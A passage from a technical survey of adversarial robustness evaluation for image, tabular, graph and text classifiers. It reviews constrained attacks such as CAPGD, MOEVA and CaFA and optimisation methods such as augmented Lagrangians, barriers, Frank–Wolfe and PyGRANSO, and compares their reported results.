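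Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have had to alter images more than in the original papers because the target was a robust network rather than an ordinary one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a much smaller study, in which eight participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of real photographs. For the paper's own attack, which searches a latent space, the figure was 19.0%, about the same as for attacks in pixel space. The two studies differ on how visible DiffAttack's changes are, but in both, people accepted its images less readily than real ones.

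A visibly altered image can still be a valid test of recognition, since a lizard with an unnatural red tint is still a lizard and a classifier should recognise it. SCOOTER therefore refutes the claim that these attacks are invisible, but does not show how many of their images are invalid tests. The validity of ACA's images is more doubtful, because Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

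Automatic checks were a poor substitute for people. Natural Color Fool ranked first on eight image-quality measures combined, although people rated it worst. Even the measure closest to human judgement rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings. The language model GPT-4o identified 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It could screen out obvious failures for about five dollars per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study, but passing this screen is weak evidence that an image would look unmodified to people.

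### Generator-based evaluations in 2026

Text-guided image editors let an attack search over written instructions. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) have a language model propose three edits to a photograph, one each to the background, the weather and the materials or colours. An image editor applies the edits, and the attack scores each result by the target network's margin loss. The language model then refines the best edit and avoids features of the others. The attack also combines edits, such as a snowy background and a metallic surface, and keeps a combination only if it raises the score. It needs no gradients and may query the target network at most 100 times per image.

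Across eight ImageNet networks, the attack succeeded on 78% to 98% of images, with an average of 6 to 14 queries per success. Earlier attacks did worse with the same number of queries, but most of them had to stay inside a small norm ball, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a better search from that of a much larger set of allowed changes. The new set has no ε and contains whatever the editor produces and the checker accepts. The checker is the same language model that proposes the edits. Song and colleagues did not ask people whether the images looked natural or kept their labels, and GPT-4o's record in SCOOTER is a reason to do so.

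The instructions often worked on other photographs of the same class. Song and colleagues applied instructions found with one network to 21,500 new photographs and tested 11 networks on the results. On average, the networks mislabelled 43.8% of the edited images. As described, that figure includes photographs the networks would have mislabelled without any edit, and the ordinary ImageNet network that Engstrom's team tested gets 24% of unaltered images wrong. Comparing the attack with a version that lacked feedback, structured proposals and combinations is a fairer measure of what the search contributes. That version reached 31.3%, so these parts of the search account for about 12 percentage points.

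Finding one failure is easier than mapping where the failures lie. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) attempt the harder task by fitting a statistical model to the scores observed so far and placing some queries near the predicted edge of each failure region and others inside it. They tested the method on mathematical functions with known answers, in which failures filled 5% of the space. With 100 parameters and 650 queries, the model identified at best about 23% of the failures on one of these functions, and about 60% of the points it marked as failures were actual failures. A latent space can have hundreds of dimensions, so even a careful search of one is far less complete than a grid over three parameters.

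Researchers can also use generators to compare classifiers. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts readable attributes, such as a bird's wing colour, and then chooses a label from them. Their generator can either apply a latent change of limited ℓ2 length or flip up to a set number of attributes. When they ran Auto-PGD through the generator on bird images, the bottleneck model was more robust to latent changes than the ordinary network, but less robust to attribute changes. Under random latent changes, however, its prediction changed more often than the ordinary network's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

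The reference labels in this comparison are weak. Generated birds have no certain species, so Zhang and colleagues used only images on which both classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. They kept that label after changing the bird's attributes. Flipping 5 of the generator's 15 attributes could well turn a bird into a different species. A classifier that then changes its answer may be right, but the evaluation counts it as an error.

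Zhang and colleagues also compute certificates in latent space. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the latent code many times and take the classifier's most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the answer cannot change for any latent change shorter than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.128. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can make, and it applies to a classifier that receives a latent code. A real photograph comes without one, so using the certificate on photographs would require inversion, with its reconstruction errors.

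## Rules on tables, graphs and text

Many classifiers take tables as input instead of images. Each row describes one loan, web address or network connection, and each column holds one feature, such as a debt or a type of employment. A changed row can be close to the original in every norm and still describe something that cannot exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, on tabular data. The attack put values as high as 247,739 in a column that should hold only category codes.

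For tables, S(x) therefore contains the rows that obey a list of rules and, usually, also lie within some distance of x. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks, and counted how many studies enforced each kind of rule:

- Fixed features, such as a date of birth, must not change (33 studies).
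- Each feature must keep its type and range, so a count stays a whole number and a category stays on the list (38 studies).
- Relations between features must hold, such as "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt" (28 studies).

Only 13 studies enforced all three. An attack can easily keep features fixed by setting their gradients to zero, and it can enforce most types and ranges by clipping or rounding. Relations between features are harder to enforce, because changing one feature can make another wrong.

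Norms also measure changes of category poorly. Networks usually receive a category as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. Switching category changes two entries by 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.41, whereas moving a numerical feature scaled from 0 to 1 across its whole range is a distance of 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that an ℓ2 budget therefore either almost rules out changes of category or allows very large changes to numerical features.

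### A loan record

Suppose a classifier computes a risk score, total debt in thousands of dollars plus five times the number of open accounts, and rejects any application that scores above 85. It correctly rejects the applicant below, who scores 90. An attack takes a sign step of 4% of each feature's range. The range is 150 for total debt and 10 for open accounts.

| | Mortgage debt | Card debt | Total debt | Open accounts | Score |
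|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 90 |
| After the gradient step | 60 | 10 | 64 | 3.6 | 82 |
| After repair | 60 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 90 |
| A valid alternative | 60 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 84 |

The step gets the loan approved, but the total no longer equals the sum of its parts, and the number of accounts becomes 3.6 when it must be whole. Recomputing the total and rounding the accounts restores the original record exactly, so repeating the step and the repair makes no progress. Lowering card debt to 4 and recomputing the total would give an approved record that obeys both rules. The attack misses this record because the classifier uses only the total, so the gradient with respect to card debt is zero.

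One solution is to search only over the features that can vary freely. If the attack substitutes mortgage debt plus card debt for total debt, both parts get a slope of 1, and the rule holds at every step. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two such attacks. ConAML, for industrial control systems, follows the gradient through the independent features and then adjusts the dependent ones, while FENCE updates a feature together with those that depend on it. Substitution works for equations, but not for a rule such as "if the address contains 'http', it must contain a slash".

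A second difficulty is that the correct label for the valid record in the table may have changed. An applicant who really pays off 6,000 dollars may have become a better risk, in which case approval is no longer a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a clearer example, in which changing only employment status, from "employed" to "unemployed", could justify a rejection. They found only six studies that tried to preserve the original label. They also report the contrary view of Kireev and colleagues, who consider an attack a real threat if the attacker gets what they want with a possible record, even if the correct label has changed. This view is reasonable for fraud losses, but robust accuracy assumes that the original label still applies.

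### Penalties and repairs

Constrained PGD (CPGD) is a penalty method that turns each rule into its own penalty. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, list the translations:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a is one of several values | Distance from a to the nearest of them |
| Both of two rules hold | Sum of their penalties |
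| At least one of two rules holds | Smaller of their penalties |

CPGD maximises the classification loss minus the sum of the penalties, and projects onto the norm ball after each step. In the loan example, a total of 64 with parts that add up to 70 incurs a penalty of 6. Lowering card debt reduces this penalty, so the attack now has a reason to change a feature that the classifier ignores. As with any penalty method, though, the final record may still break a rule. (*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adjusts the weights of the penalties during the search, a method that belongs with the general theory of penalties.)

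Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that CPGD's search method made it a weak attack. Their replacement, CAPGD, keeps CPGD's penalties and takes its step-size rule and momentum from Auto-PGD. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball. It also repairs the record at each iteration by recomputing every feature that an equation determines from the others.

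They tested five network designs on data about phishing addresses, loans, hospital patients and botnets (groups of hijacked computers). The ℓ2 budget was 0.5. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses, and counted an invalid output as a failed attack. The table compares versions of the attack on two of the five designs.

| Attack | TabTransformer, phishing data | TabNet, loan data |
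|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 67.4% |
| CPGD | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| CAPGD without adaptive steps | 34.6% | 7.3% |
| CAPGD without the random start | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| CAPGD without repair | 10.9% | 30.4% |
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 6.3% |

On the phishing data, CAPGD lowered robust accuracy by 81 percentage points more than CPGD did. The adaptive steps contributed most to this difference, and the repair contributed nothing. CPGD's published schedule starts with a step of ε/10 and, in a run of ten iterations, divides it by ten after each iteration. If each step follows a gradient scaled to length 1, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, all ten together cover at most a ninth of the budget, so CPGD had little chance of succeeding whatever the rules were.

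Repair did matter on the loan data, which has ten relations, seven of them non-linear. Removing repair raised TabNet's score by 24 points. The search was still unreliable on this dataset. Against STG, another loan classifier, the strongest attack that Simonetto and colleagues built left robust accuracy at 38.5% with a budget of 1 but 48.9% with a budget of 5, so the attack missed valid adversarial examples at the larger budget.

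### The botnet data

CAPGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five networks on the botnet data, which has 756 features (432 changeable) and 360 linear constraints. One rule forbids the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and another caps packet size at 1,500 bytes. Running CAPGD for 100 iterations instead of 10 made no difference to the combined attack described below.

MOEVA, an older attack, uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. It keeps a population of 200 candidate records, combines and mutates them to produce 100 more in each generation, and selects the best for the next. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes its three separate objectives: a low probability for the correct class, a small distance from the original and a small total penalty. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then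 runs MOEVA on the records that CAPGD failed to break. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone on the other datasets, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where the CAPGD stage was wasted.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA or CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
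| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Valid adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every record on three of the five networks, and CAPGD found none of them. RLN is the most worrying case because it looked robust after the standard MOEVA search but had no robustness after a longer one. TabTransformer and STG may be robust within this budget, or a better search may find adversarial examples for them. When the budget was ten times larger, TabTransformer's score fell to 86.5% and STG's did not change.

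Simonetto and colleagues do not isolate why CAPGD failed. Its scores do not show whether it kept producing invalid records or never fooled the networks, since both count as correct classifications. Invalid records seem the more likely explanation, because a single broken rule out of 360 disqualifies a record and the repair corrects only features that an equation determines. Adding the penalties to the loss also sets in advance how much rule-breaking the attack accepts for a given gain in loss. MOEVA avoids this by treating loss and rule-breaking as separate objectives, and it can keep a valid record in the population while it tries riskier changes to others.

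CAPGD projects only onto the norm ball, so the result is not strong evidence that gradients are useless under such rules. Linear constraints define a convex set, so a gradient attack could project onto it exactly, for instance with Dykstra's algorithm, and then handle whole numbers and categories separately. Such an attack might do much better on the botnet data, but Simonetto and colleagues did not test one.

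### Rules mined from data

Writing 360 rules by hand takes expertise that an evaluator may not have. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts rules from the training data with a database tool called FastADC. The tool looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that almost never hold together. For example, if all the links on a web page are empty, 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. Each rule may have exceptions in up to 1% of the data, so that one corrupted row doesn't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA keeps about 5,000 of the rules.

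The attack, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range and limits numerical changes to a thirtieth of that range. It rounds integer features to whole numbers at every step. For categorical features, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total, so small gradients can add up over many steps and cause a switch.

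CaFA then projects the result onto the mined rules with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver may change only the features that CaFA frees, and the rest keep their values from the attack. CaFA frees the least constrained features first and uses bisection to find the smallest number that must be free, up to half of all features. This is a projection only in a loose sense, because the solver returns a valid record that agrees with the attack on most features but isn't necessarily the nearest one. The solver also doesn't take the classifier into account, so it can undo the attack, as the repair did in the loan example.

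Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this cost on ordinary fully connected networks. A feasible success both fools the network and obeys the mined rules.

| Data | Fools network, before → after projection | Obeys rules, before → after | Feasible success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 99.8% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 88.5% | 19.3% → 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 77.1% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 56.7% | 9.9% → 28.4% |
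| Income | 86.6% → 72.6% | 16.7% → 54.0% | 16.3% → 32.5% |

Projection eliminated about a fifth of the phishing successes but more than tripled the number that were feasible. MOEVA's feasible success rates on the same data were 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5%. CPGD fooled the phishing network on 99.4% of records but obeyed the rules on only 3.7%. Its penalty weight in this test was 0.1, which was probably too low. The comparison did not include CAPGD. Djilani and colleagues later left CaFA out of their tests because FastADC could not handle the number of constraints in their data.

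The mined rules are also only an estimate of the true ones. On the bank data, they rejected 11.7% of genuine test records. When Ben-Tov and colleagues altered valid records to break known rules, the mined rules caught 75.1% of the violations. S(x) therefore excludes some real records and includes some impossible ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to edit real phishing sites by hand to match the attack's output, and evaded the detector with up to about 55% of 11 sites. One edit lengthened the address by one character, removed a digit from it and added an email function to code that never runs. The mined rules did not help here, because they did not cover subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links. A version of CaFA that changed few features and ignored the rules produced workable edits at least as often as one that followed them.

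### Whether rules make a model more robust

Sheatsley and colleagues argued in 2021 that such rules make models considerably harder to attack. They mined rules with a different method, based on an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, and their attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues mined rules the same way and reached 87.6%. They attribute the difference mainly to better handling of features with different scales and to changing fewer features during projection. Their account is one-sided, perhaps unavoidably, since Sheatsley and colleagues had published no code. When Ben-Tov's team rebuilt Sheatsley's version of PGD, it reached only 32.4%, well below the 60% originally reported.

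The Valiant rules were also loose. They caught only 7.9% of deliberate violations on the bank data, so an attack could satisfy them without producing a realistic record. When Ben-Tov and colleagues applied stricter rule sets of their own to that data, CaFA's feasible success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Adding a rule shrinks S(x), so true robust accuracy cannot fall, and Sheatsley and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain, because stricter rules also make the search harder, and an attack may fail on records where a better one would succeed. The rules also don't change the network, so they protect it only if real attackers have to obey them, and there is no guarantee of that when a rule rejects genuine records.

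### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL, learn from large numbers of synthetic tables. They classify rows of a new table without further training, using a set of labelled examples from that table, called the context. Djilani and colleagues attacked both models with CAPGD and CAA. They left out the botnet data because these models handle at most 500 features.

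| Model and data | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |

An evaluator who used only CAPGD would have called TabICL robust on the phishing data. Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised ones. The loan data support this, since STG, a specialised network, kept 52.6%. But on the phishing data, both foundation models did better under CAA than three of the five specialised networks, which scored between 8% and 11%.

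Their proposed defence replaces examples in the context with attacked versions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When they generated these examples with CAPGD, TabPFNv2 reached 94.7% on the phishing data under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as without the defence. Generating the examples with CAA raised the CAA figure to 69.4%. As with Wasserstein attacks, training against a weak attack mostly produced resistance to that attack.

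More recent tests have not always enforced the rules. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used a simplified attack inspired by CAPGD that could change every feature. The paper acknowledges that its largest budgets may be unrealistic for some features. Any successes against network-intrusion detectors may therefore include traffic that no attacker could send.

### Relaxing choices in graphs and text

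Some inputs consist entirely of discrete choices. For example, a graph classifier might label an account as fraudulent from its links to other accounts, and an attacker can add or remove links. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible links, and a gradient does not directly measure the effect of flipping one. Attacks therefore relax the yes-or-no choice for each possible flip e to a number sₑ between 0 and 1. The sum of these numbers cannot exceed the budget k.

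The relaxed set is convex, and the projection works like the one for an ℓ1 ball with a cap on each entry, here at 1. PGD can then search as usual, but its answer may include fractional links, so the attack has to round it, for example by making the k flips with the largest values.

Rounding can erase all of the search's improvement in the loss. Suppose there are three possible flips, a budget of one, and a margin loss of 4s₁s₂ + 0.8s₃ − 0.5, so the first two flips increase the loss only when made together.

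| s₁, s₂, s₃ | Margin loss | Classifier fooled | A real graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The best relaxed answer is half of each of the first two flips. Rounding it to either one lowers the margin loss by 1 and makes the attack fail, although the third flip alone would have succeeded. Treating the values as probabilities and drawing flips at random also fails, because every draw makes no flip, makes one useless flip or exceeds the budget. Both methods fail because the flips interact. If the loss were linear in s, some set of whole flips would always be among the best relaxed answers, and rounding to it would not lower the loss.

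Text attacks relax the choice of words in a similar way. At each position, the attacker may pick from a list of candidates, usually words of similar meaning. The relaxation gives the candidates weights that add up to 1 and feeds the network the weighted average of their word vectors. The possible weights form a simplex, so the sorting method used for ℓ1 balls gives the projection.

A weighted average of word representations may not correspond to any word. Suppose a review classifier represents "superb" by 1 and "terrific" by −1, and the margin loss is 0.4 − |v| for a word represented by v. Equal weights give v = 0 and a margin loss of 0.4, so the relaxed attack succeeds. Either actual word gives a margin loss of −0.6, so the attack fails. An evaluator who counted the relaxed result as a success would be reporting an attack that works with neither word.

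Categorical features in tables pose the same problem. TabNet represents each category by a vector, and CaFA moves this vector along the gradient before picking the category with the nearest vector. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe OMPGS, an attack that relies less on rounding. It uses the gradient only to choose which feature to change, then tries actual values for that feature and continues until the classifier errs. This takes more runs of the classifier, but every candidate it scores contains real categories.

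## Methods that avoid repeated projection

For most sets other than norm balls, the projection that PGD needs after every step is slow or only approximate. Several older optimisation methods handle a constraint without projecting, and some newer ones project only once or train a network to imitate the projection. A one-variable problem shows how the older methods differ. The attack maximises a loss of 3x subject to x ≤ 1, so the solution is x = 1.

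### Penalty methods

To maximise a loss of 3x subject to x ≤ 1 without projection, the search can subtract a penalty proportional to the violation and maximise 3x − λ·max(0, x − 1). The maximum is exactly at x = 1 when λ is above 3, but x grows without bound when λ is below 3. This threshold of 3 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the maximum loss rises as the limit on x loosens.

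A very large λ prevents the search from moving indefinitely past the limit but makes it erratic. With λ = 100, the slope is 3 inside the limit and −97 outside it, so a search with step size 0.1 that goes just past 1 lands near −8.7 on the next step. The search needs tiny steps to settle, and these also slow it down where the constraint doesn't matter.

Squaring the violation removes the jump in slope. The search then maximises 3x − (β/2)·max(0, x − 1)², which peaks at 1 + 3/β. The peak is at 1.3 for β = 10 and 1.003 for β = 1,000, so every finite β gives an infeasible answer. A large β also limits the step size, because step sizes above 2/β make the search bounce across the boundary. For β = 1,000 the limit is 0.002, so if the loss rises along the boundary with a slope of 1, the search takes 500 steps to move one unit along it. This is called ill-conditioning, and Liu and O'Neill (2026),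 in *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, describe it as the common weakness of pure penalty methods.

No single weight suits every image. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the best weight varied by orders of magnitude between images and between models. Attacks in the style of Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search with several weights, which multiplies the running time.

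### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian method keeps the squared penalty and adds y, a running estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. For a constraint c(x) ≤ 0, each round maximises

loss(x) − max(0, y + β·c(x))² / (2β)

over x, and then replaces y with max(0, y + β·c(x)). In the example, c(x) = x − 1. With β = 10 and y = 0, the first round gives x = 1.3, as the plain penalty did, and y becomes 3. The second round gives x = 1 exactly, although β is still only 10. With a curved loss the method needs more rounds, but the multiplier still spares it from using a huge β.

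Liu and O'Neill raise β only when the violation has not shrunk enough since the previous round. They found that a fixed schedule can raise it far too quickly. Their theory requires smooth functions and a condition that stops the search from stalling at infeasible points, and it guarantees only a nearly feasible, nearly stationary point. They tested the method on standard optimisation problems and a classification task, not on adversarial attacks.

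Rony and colleagues adapted the idea to the min-radius form, where the constraint is that the label must be wrong. The standard method finishes a whole search before each multiplier update, which made it too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps. They instead updated the multiplier at every step, which made it fluctuate, so they smoothed it with a moving average. On one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 change from 2.13 to 1.71.

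Their attack requires a distance with usable gradients, but it doesn't need to project onto that distance's ball. The table shows the median LPIPS distance at which each attack fooled a network, averaged over three networks per dataset using the geometric mean. Smaller distances mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method, several weights | 0.0047 | 0.0207 | 6,658 and 4,950 |
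| Lagrangian attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, searching over budgets | 0.0539 | 0.0579 | 1,118 and 1,211 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 100 steps | 0.0247 | 0.0159 | 100 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

The penalty method did best on CIFAR-10 but used more than six times as many passes as the longer augmented Lagrangian run. On ImageNet, the augmented Lagrangian did better than the penalty method even with 100 steps. An evaluator who used the Lagrangian attack alone would have overestimated the typical ImageNet radius at least fivefold.

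A general method can still perform worse than one built for a particular norm. On ImageNet, the augmented Lagrangian attack found adversarial changes with a median ℓ1 size of 12.1, compared with 7.6 for FMN, which uses the geometry of the ℓ1 ball. However, FMN found no adversarial example for about 6% of the images, while the augmented Lagrangian attack succeeded on all of them.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* introduces CAP, an attack for tabular data that minimises the ℓ2 size of the change. CAP, which is a different method from CAPGD, gives each rule its own multiplier and penalty weight. It updates all the multipliers after each gradient step. At regular intervals, it also raises the weights of the rules that the record still breaks, up to a limit such as 10,000.

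With an ℓ2 limit of 0.4 and 300 iterations, CAP succeeded on 45.2% of loan records and the evolutionary attack MOEVA on 19.4%. When both had 625 iterations and MOEVA had a population ten times larger, MOEVA succeeded on 69.4% and CAP on 56.6%, so CAP missed valid adversarial examples for at least 12.8% of the records. MOEVA took about six times as long per iteration. On network-intrusion data, the success rates in the longer runs were 94.4% for CAP and 95.6% for MOEVA, and MOEVA took about 70 times as long per iteration.

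CAP succeeded on 90.4% of records from a water-treatment plant, but this is weaker evidence because the only rule there was a linear one learned from the data. CAP also needs rules with gradients, so rounding categories remains difficult.

Multipliers do not guarantee feasibility. In Chzhen and Donti's tests on a set made of two crescents, a penalty method ended at a feasible point in 10% to 20% of problems and an augmented Lagrangian method in 11% to 21%. The augmented Lagrangian method used estimated gradients, which may have weakened it.

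### Barriers

A barrier method approaches the boundary from inside the feasible region. In the example it maximises 3x + μ·log(1 − x), which falls to minus infinity as x approaches 1. The peak is at 1 − μ/3, which moves from 0.9 to 0.999 as μ falls from 0.3 to 0.003, so the method lowers μ in stages. It must start at a feasible point and shorten any step that crosses the boundary, where the logarithm is undefined.

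Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack*, used a barrier for the min-radius form. Their attack adds increasing amounts of noise to an image until the network mislabels it. The attack then reduces the distance to the original image, while a barrier on the margin between the top wrong class and the correct class keeps the label wrong. If a step restores the correct label, the attack repeatedly halves the step. This moves the image back toward the previous one, which was misclassified, so the label eventually becomes wrong again. Every image the attack accepts after finding its starting image is therefore an adversarial example.

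However, the search usually stays in the region where it began. In the earlier example with a gap between 0.2 and 0.8, a barrier search that starts at 0 and takes small steps stays below 0.2 and never finds the worst case at 1.5. Finlay and colleagues note that the misclassified region may also be non-convex or disconnected. They suggest running the attack from several random starts, but did not do so in their tests.

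At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the barrier attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 98.7% of images, compared with 75.8% for an iterative gradient-sign attack. The gradient-sign attack ran with a software package's default settings, so its low score on CIFAR-10 may reflect poor tuning. On ImageNet, where success meant removing the correct label from the top five, the gradient-sign attack succeeded on 99.6% of images and the barrier attack on 95.2%. The barrier attack could take up to 25,000 steps per image.

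A barrier method also needs an accurate measure of the distance to the boundary. In Chzhen and Donti's tests, a barrier method that estimated this distance from local samples ended at a feasible point in only 77% to 80% of problems.

### Frank–Wolfe

The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the projection with a linear problem. Let g be the gradient of the loss and δ the current change. The method finds the allowed change v with the largest g·v, then moves part of the way towards it:

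δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

A common choice for the weight γ at iteration k, counting from zero, is 2/(k + 2). On a norm ball, v is the steepest step scaled to the full budget. In ℓ1, this step puts the whole budget on the entry with the largest gradient.

With an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 and a first gradient of (3, −1, 2), v = (0.4, 0, 0). Since γ starts at 1, δ becomes equal to v. If the next gradient is (1, −1, 2), v becomes (0, 0, 0.4) and γ is 2/3, so δ becomes (0.133, 0, 0.267). Its magnitudes still add up to 0.4, so no projection is necessary.

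The new δ is a weighted average of two allowed changes, so on a convex set it is always allowed. Convexity also makes g·(v − δ) a test for stationarity, since it is never negative and is zero exactly when no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. For smooth losses that aren't concave, this quantity provably approaches zero, but the attack may not find the worst case.

On a non-convex set, the averaging step can produce a point outside the set. For example, if an attack may change only one entry, the two steps above change two. Frank–Wolfe in effect searches the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because a linear function has the same maximum over both. If the rule allows 20 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1 each, the hull also contains a change of 0.0065 to every value.

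*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares the method with PGD on ℓ1 balls. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy, ten steps of Frank–Wolfe reduced accuracy to 92.08%, while ten steps of PGD reduced it to 94.19%. Adding momentum, or "away steps" that remove weight from earlier bad choices of v, made almost no difference.

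This is weak evidence for preferring Frank–Wolfe. The budget was 64/255, about a fiftieth of the usual 12, so neither attack could have much effect. PGD also spread that budget over an average of 2,957 colour values, while Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three. PGD's average change was therefore far too small to remain after rounding to whole brightness steps. PGD would probably have done better with the sparse steps that suit ℓ1 balls.

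The reported speed advantage is doubtful as well. Ten steps took 0.013 seconds per image for Frank–Wolfe and 1.3 seconds for PGD. But a one-step gradient-sign attack, which needs one gradient and no costly projection, took 0.154 seconds, about 120 times as long as one step of Frank–Wolfe. The gap must therefore come mostly from how the programs ran. On a vision transformer, the two methods took similar times, and five steps left 97.21% accuracy with Frank–Wolfe and 97.28% with PGD. (The accuracies printed for ten Frank–Wolfe steps on the transformer repeat those of the other network exactly, so they are probably a copying error.)

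The evidence for Frank–Wolfe is better on Wasserstein balls, where Wu and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe attack was almost as strong as their attack using exact projection.

### PyGRANSO with constraint folding

PyGRANSO is a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Liang and colleagues adapted it to robustness evaluation, and their version outperformed the specialised attacks on LPIPS balls. The solver requires the loss and constraints to be differentiable almost everywhere, so it can handle kinks such as those of ReLU units and the ℓ∞ norm. It does not require projection or a convex set.

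The solver uses sequential quadratic programming, which replaces the problem at each iteration with a simpler local model. The model treats the loss and each constraint c as linear near the current point and adds a curvature term. For a step d, the solver minimises

−μ·g·d + Σ max(0, c + ∇c·d) + ½dᵀHd,

where the sum runs over the constraints and predicts the total violation after the step. The matrix H estimates curvature from how the gradients changed over earlier steps, a technique known as BFGS. The weight μ says how much the loss matters compared with the violation.

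The solver adjusts μ automatically. If the step reduces the predicted violation by less than a set fraction of what a step that ignored the loss would achieve, the solver lowers μ and solves the model again. It then searches along d for a step length that improves the weighted sum of loss and actual violation.

In the one-variable example, the search starts at x = 0 with μ = 1 and H = 1. The model's best step is 2, which would exceed the limit. If the solver halves μ, the best step is 1, and x lands on the limit. If H stays at 1, the next model's best step is 0.5, which would exceed the limit again, so the solver halves μ to 0.25. The best step is then zero, and the search stops at the right answer. This is still a penalty method, but it revises the relative weight at each step instead of running a separate search for each weight.

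#### Folding, reformulating and clipping

Each iteration gets harder as the number of constraints grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with a lower and an upper limit. Liang and colleagues combine these limits into one constraint. They replace each constraint value c with max(c, 0), which is zero when the limit holds, and require the ℓ2 norm of the results to be at most zero. If two colour values are 1.03 and −0.04 and the rest are valid, the violations are 0.03 and 0.04, and the norm is 0.05.

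Folding leaves the allowed set unchanged but creates a kink at its boundary, which is why the solver must handle non-smooth functions. The folded constraint is also flat inside the set, so the local model does not reflect the boundary until the search has crossed it. In the examples Liang and colleagues plot, folding still greatly reduced both the time and the number of iterations.

The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is zero except at the entries with the largest change, so a search that follows it may correct only a few pixels at a time. Liang and colleagues therefore rewrite the ℓ∞ limit as a separate bound on each entry and combine those bounds into one constraint.

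They also clip the loss, because otherwise the solver may keep raising it and make little progress towards feasibility. They cap the margin loss at 0.01, since a positive margin already means the predicted label is wrong. They cap cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below 1/10, so some other class must have a higher one. Once the loss reaches its cap, its gradient is zero and the solver only has to restore feasibility.

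#### Knowing when to stop

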